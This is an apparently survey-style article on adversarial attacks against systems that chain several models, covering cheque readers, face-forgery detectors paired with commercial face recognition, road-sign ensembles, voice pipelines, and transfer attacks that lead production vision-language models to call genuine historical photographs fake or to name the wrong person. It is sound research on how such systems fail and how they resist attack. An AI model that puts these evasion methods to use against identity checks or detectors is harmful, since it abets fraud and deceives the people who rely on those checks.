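Many deployed systems pass an image through more than one model. A cheque reader may use one model to find the handwritten amount and another to transcribe it. An online identity check may use one model to decide whether a face is genuine and another to match it to a customer. An attacker who uploads an image sees only the final decision.

A decision-based attack works on such a system in principle, because the attacker can treat the whole system as one function. If h₁ is the first model and h₂ the second, that function is

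F(x) = h₂(h₁(x))

The attacker only needs to learn from each query whether F(x) is the wanted decision. The attack uses no gradients from the system, so it can run unchanged when a crop or a yes-or-no gate separates the models. Either one would interrupt the gradient calculation in a white-box attack.

### What the attack needs

Several conditions that a single classifier usually meets without difficulty can fail in a longer system:

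- The attacker can see the final decision, and the same image gets the same decision every time. HopSkipJump's binary search can't recover from a wrong answer.
- The attacker can find a starting image that already produces the wanted decision. If several models have to agree, this image must satisfy all of them at once.
- The earlier models still pass the altered image on. If a face detector no longer finds a face, the recognition model behind it has nothing to classify.
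- The crops and other transformations between the models don't erase the noise. A fixed preprocessor treats every image in the same way, but a model that chooses where to crop may choose differently once the image has changed.
- The query budget is large enough to bring the noise down to a useful level, and no monitor stops the attack first.

### Two boundaries at right angles

Suppose an image is at distance 3 from model A's decision boundary and 4 from model B's, and the boundaries are flat and perpendicular to each other. If the attacker moves the image by a towards A's boundary and by b towards B's, model A changes its output once a reaches 3, and model B once b reaches 4.

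If changing either model's output is enough to change the final decision, the smallest noise that works has size 3 and points straight towards A's boundary. If both outputs have to change, the closest image that changes the decision is at a = 3 and b = 4, so the smallest noise has size √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Altered image | Model A | Model B | Decision if either is enough | Decision if both must change |
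|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | unchanged | unchanged | original | original |
| a = 3.5, b = 0 | changed | unchanged | new | original |
| a = 0, b = 4.5 | unchanged | changed | new | original |
| a = 3.5, b = 4.5 | changed | changed | new | new |

Two unrelated directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so right angles are a reasonable starting point. But models that learned from similar data often share weaknesses. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the shortest routes to the two boundaries. The least noise that changes both models is then

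√((3² + 4² − 2 × 3 × 4 × c) / (1 − c²))

as long as c is below 0.75. Above that, the shortest route to B's boundary also crosses A's, and the answer is simply 4. With c = 0.5 the least noise is 4.2, and with c = −0.5, where noise that helps against one model works against the other, it is 7.0.

A white-box attacker faces the same minimum, but a decision-based attacker must also estimate two directions when both models' decisions must change. If each direction gets half of the queries, the cosine of each estimate falls by a factor of √2. While the image is still far above the minimum distance, the remaining noise is then about 1.4 times what the same queries would leave for a single flat boundary at distance 5. Removing the extra noise takes twice as many queries, and by the same calculation ten perpendicular boundaries would take ten times as many.

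The corner where the two boundaries meet is also a problem for HopSkipJump, whose convergence theorem assumes a smooth boundary. If the attack has reached a = 3 and b = 7, a distance of 7.6, and always estimates the direction perfectly, its next five distances are 7.3, 5.4, 6.7, 5.1 and 6.5. Each step leads away from one boundary, and the search back towards the original then ends at the other, sometimes farther from the original than before. These swings in distance shrink only as the step size shrinks. They matter little to an attacker who saves the closest image found so far.

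If fooling either model is enough, the attack can instead settle on an image with more noise than necessary. The image at a = 0 and b = 4 is the point on B's boundary closest to the original, so small moves along that boundary only increase the noise. The attack may stop there, even though a smaller change of 3 towards A would also have worked.

### What a single label leaves out

When both models' outputs must change, three of the four images in the table get the same answer. An attacker who tries a = 3.5 and b = 0 changes model A's output, but the system still returns the original label. The attacker cannot tell from the final decision whether an attempt failed at the first model or the second.

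HopSkipJump can partly work around this because it starts from an image that changes both models' decisions. At an image on A's part of the boundary, B's decision is already changed, so the results of the test queries depend only on A and give the direction perpendicular to A's boundary. The attack can use this direction without identifying which model's boundary it has reached.

The missing information matters more when the attack fails. The starting image may be unsuitable, the first model may have cropped the image differently, or the attacker may have made too few queries. In each case, the system returns the same decision as for the original image. An attacker who could see the models' intermediate outputs could find the cause in one query. Some systems reveal part of this information, for example by returning an error when they find no face.

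### A cheque reader whose crop moves

In *Keep on Swimming*, Collado and Stangl (2024) tested attacks on a two-model system that reads the amount on a handwritten cheque. The first model, CRAFT, locates the text, and the image is cropped to the amount. The second, Microsoft's TrOCR, turns the handwriting into characters. The goal was to make the system output a chosen wrong amount, such as 100.00 for a cheque written for 79.12.

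Suppose a cheque-reading system uses CRAFT to draw a box around the amount and a second model to read the cropped image. The attacker can query both models but has a proxy, or surrogate, only for the second. With the proxy, the attacker can compute gradients and alter the crop until the second model misreads it. But once the altered crop is pasted back into the cheque, the noise can shift CRAFT's box. The second model then receives a slightly different crop, on which the noise may no longer work.

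After a number of gradient steps, Keep on Swimming pastes the altered crop back and runs the first model again to check whether the box has moved. If it has, the attack continues from the new crop instead of the current one.

Collado and Stangl compared it with two other ways of using the same gradient attack. The plain version attacks the crop and pastes it back once. The crop-robust version averages gradients over ten random crops, so that the noise should work wherever the box ends up. The table gives averages over 20 attacks, including failed ones. The character columns give the number of single-character edits between the output and the target amount.

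| Attack | Success on the full system | Characters wrong, crop alone | Characters wrong, full system | Mean squared error | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 50 s |
| Crop-robust | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 85 s |

The plain attack shows that the first model can undo a successful attack on the second. On the crop alone, the output differed from the target amount by less than one character on average. On the full system, it differed by almost five characters, and only one attack in 20 succeeded.

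With 20 samples, 80% and 25% are 16 and 5 successes. The 95% confidence intervals are about 56–94% and 9–49%, so the improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. Collado and Stangl also used only cheques on which CRAFT had found the amount correctly.

Keep on Swimming reports perturbations 9.4% smaller than those of the crop-robust attack, measured by mean squared error. Because this measure squares the noise, the reduction in ℓ2 distance is only about 5%. The plain attack adds the least noise of the three, about 10% less than Keep on Swimming, but it rarely works.

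All three attacks use gradients, so none is decision-based. In the experiments, the "proxy" was the attacked OCR model's own image encoder. An attacker with only a similar model would probably do worse. Collado and Stangl say the procedure would also work with a gradient-free attack on the second model, but they didn't test one.

They tried HopSkipJump on the complete system. It reached the wanted output, so the system evidently had a usable starting image and a stable enough decision. But in the example they show, where an amount of 25.86 comes out as 100.00, the noise is far too obvious to be useful. This failure led them to develop their own method.

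They don't report the size of this noise or the number of queries, so we can't tell from the test how much a larger query budget would have helped. A poor result is unsurprising because the attack had to produce one exact string of characters, and targeted HopSkipJump is slow even on a single ImageNet classifier. HopSkipJump was the only decision-based attack they tried, and later ones that search fewer dimensions might leave less noise.

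### Success on one model that never reaches the others

An attack can also fail because of how a system routes its data. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied attacks meant to increase how much computation a system does instead of changing its answer. In their systems, an object detector passes each object it finds to further models. An older attack called Phantom Sponges floods the detector with false objects, which should create more work for those models.

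In a simulated wildlife-monitoring system, only objects labelled "elephant" went on to the compute-heavy classifier. Phantom Sponges left total computation at 0.96 times its normal level in this system and 0.73 times in a smart-home system. An attack that targeted the compute-heavy route raised computation about 2,000-fold and 870-fold, respectively.

The exact factors are a poor guide to real deployments, because Li and colleagues used untrained model weights and gave the attacker full access. The older attack also slowed both systems even though it reduced computation, raising the running time to 2.4 times normal in the wildlife system and 1.2 times normal in the smart-home system. But the reason it failed also applies to misclassification. Changing the first model's output has no effect on the final decision unless the change sends the image where the attacker wants it to go.

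### Forged faces that must pass two models

A face forgery detector labels a photograph of a face as real or manipulated. The attacker starts with a forged face and wants the label "real". In *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that HopSkipJump, RayS and a similar attack called SignFlip had success rates close to zero when they started from random noise. These attacks need a starting image that the detector labels "real", but detectors label noisy faces as fake because noise is itself a form of manipulation.

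A genuine photograph of another face solves this problem, since the detector already labels it "real", but traces of that photograph can remain in the result. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore first alter the genuine face using gradients from a public face-recognition network. Such networks respond to many of the same facial features as forgery detectors, so this step improves the starting image without access to the detector. Their attack then adds noise in the frequency domain and uses label queries to reduce it.

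The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The attacks started from the same real face where their design allowed it. The first figure in each cell is for the FaceForensics++ dataset and the second is for CelebDF.

| Detector | HopSkipJump | RayS | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% / 70% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Xception | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
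| EfficientNet-b4 | 96% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| ViT-B | 80% / 18% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| F3Net | 83% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| M2TR | 81% / 34% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

RayS succeeds on practically every image or on none, as one would expect if the outcome depends mainly on whether its fixed starting pattern gets the label "real". The new attack often needs a median of only 12 queries, ten of which go into its first binary search. In those cases, the result is due almost entirely to a good starting image.

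The forged face is usually useless to an attacker if it no longer resembles the right person. In an identity check, it has to change the forgery detector's output without changing the recognition model's. In the example with two boundaries, this means crossing A's boundary while staying on the original side of B's. Extra noise can help the face cross A's boundary but can also push it across B's.

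Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on two commercial Tencent services, one for forgery detection and one for face recognition. They used 100 forged frames and at most 1,000 queries for each.

| Attack | Limit of 16 grey levels: passed detection | Passed both | Limit of 32 grey levels: passed detection | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignFlip | 40 | 21 | 74 | 24 |
| RayS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
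| New attack | 66 | 38 | 75 | 27 |

(The paper describes the recognition rates as covering only the images that passed detection. The figures don't correspond to whole numbers of images on that reading, so the table treats them as shares of all 100.)

Doubling the noise limit let the new attack get 9 more images past the forgery detector, but 11 fewer passed both the detector and the face recognition service. A test of the detector alone would have favoured the larger limit. Some of the recognition failures are not due to the noise, since even forgeries without added noise matched the right person only 74% of the time in a separate test on FaceForensics++.

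RayS failed for a different reason. Its starting pattern turned the image black, so the service could not find a face and refused the request. The forgery detector may have been just as vulnerable as the others, but no image from RayS reached it.

### Road signs and a vote among 19 models

Some systems combine several models to make attacks harder. Gürel, Qi and colleagues built one for 12 types of road sign (*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). A main network classifies the whole sign, and 18 auxiliary models look for features such as an octagonal border, an arrow or the digits of a speed limit.

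Rules connect these features to the signs. A stop sign must have an octagonal border, so if the main network's answer is "stop sign" and the border model finds no octagon, the evidence conflicts. For each possible answer, the system adds up the weights of the models and rules that agree with it:

probability of an answer ∝ exp(sum of the weights that agree with it)

An attacker therefore doesn't have to change all 19 models. It is enough to change a group whose combined weight tips the balance.

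For a simplified two-class version, Gürel and colleagues prove that the accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − q)²)

where n is the number of auxiliary models of each of two kinds, those that support an answer and those that rule it out. An auxiliary model supplies its evidence when it should with probability p and when it shouldn't with probability q. With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and n = 5, the bound is 97%. The proof assumes that the models make their errors independently. An attacker who optimises against the whole system looks for images on which several models fail together, so the bound may not hold where it matters most.

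The black-box tests are transfer attacks. Gürel and colleagues used the complete system to label training images, trained a surrogate on those labels and attacked the surrogate with PGD. The table shows the accuracy that remained with an ordinary main network. For comparison, the last column gives the system's accuracy when the attack used the main network's own gradients.

| ℓ∞ limit in grey levels | Main network alone, surrogate attack | Full system, surrogate attack | Full system, gradients of main network |
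|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 60.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 37.6% | 56.1% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 24.3% | 37.5% | 26.1% |

The additional models help, but the system still misclassifies almost a quarter of the signs at a noise limit of 8 grey levels. An attack using exact gradients for one of the 19 models caused more errors than an attack using a surrogate for all of them. That comparison is slightly uneven because the two tests used different settings for training the weights.

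The benefit is much smaller when the main network is already robust. With one adversarially trained main network, the other models reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 68.4% at the largest limit.

These figures probably overstate how well the system would withstand a determined attacker. Some of its steps have no gradient, so Gürel and colleagues could not run an ordinary white-box attack on the whole system. They could have run a decision-based attack on it, but their tests didn't include one.

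### Audio filters and surrogate pipelines

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that identify a speaker by voice. Each system processes the signal and then passes it to a single classifier, so it is closer to the image classifiers with preprocessing than to a system of several models. The results still show how a pipeline can affect noise that passes through it.

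In one test, a gradient-free attack placed its noise at high frequencies, where people hear less well. After 1,000 rounds, it had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 31.3% on 150 recordings. When Travers and colleagues passed the same recordings through a filter that removes frequencies above 7 kHz, accuracy rose to 79.3%. With a 6.5 kHz filter, it was 92%. They didn't adapt the attack to the filters, so these figures don't show how well the filters would work against an attacker who knew about them.

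Another surrogate processed raw audio in a single network. Attacks on it transferred to a conventional pipeline and could reduce the pipeline's accuracy from 93% to zero, but they needed 10 to 100 times as much noise as white-box attacks on that pipeline. Running more optimisation steps on the surrogate made the attacks transfer less well, because the noise became too specific to the surrogate.

Voice systems can also check for signs of tampering between stages. Travers and colleagues point out that attacks that query only the final output can't measure how unusual the signal looks at these points. A decision-based attacker could therefore find a recording that gets the wanted label but still triggers a check whose result the system doesn't reveal.

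### Transfer attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, and the services built on them may add web search or image generation. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked several production models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, without access to their weights. They ran PGD on a group of public CLIP image encoders and submitted the resulting images to the production models. For most images, the perturbation had an ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels.

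In one experiment, eight photographs of well-documented historical events were altered so that the models would describe them as fake. Each model answered five times per photograph. The share of answers that called the photographs fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

Another experiment used photographs of ten public figures, altered so that a model would name a different person from the group. Across 90 pairs of people, the four models that agreed to identify people gave the intended wrong name in 22% to 54% of cases and failed to give the right name in 84% to 96%. As with decision-based attacks, it is much harder to get a particular wrong answer than to get any wrong answer.

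The same noise sometimes worked on several systems. An altered photograph of one public figure also led Google's reverse image search to return results for a different one. Adding a search tool to a vision-language model may therefore protect it less than the example with perpendicular boundaries suggests, because the search engine can share the model's weakness.

Images with a lot of text were harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 32 grey levels for photographs of medicine packaging, and suspect that the attacks were harder because the models could read the text. This explanation fits the cheque reader only loosely, since its only source of information was the handwriting under attack.

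A transfer attack avoids some of the problems a decision-based attack has with these models. It doesn't need a starting image that already gets the answer the attacker wants, and the models' answers don't have to be stable while the attacker computes the noise. For seven of the eight historical photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five attempts, even though some models usually answered correctly. HopSkipJump's binary search would often go wrong with answers that vary this much. The attacker would also have to convert each written reply to a yes or no for the search.

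A transfer attack gets no feedback from the target that it could use to reduce its noise, so the success rates at 8 grey levels don't show how little noise would have been enough. As a rough comparison, targeted HopSkipJump on an ImageNet classifier had a median ℓ∞ distance of 23 grey levels after 20,000 queries. Most of the attacks on vision-language models were limited to about a third of that, but they often missed their target, and they relied on public encoders being similar enough to those in the production models for the attack to transfer.
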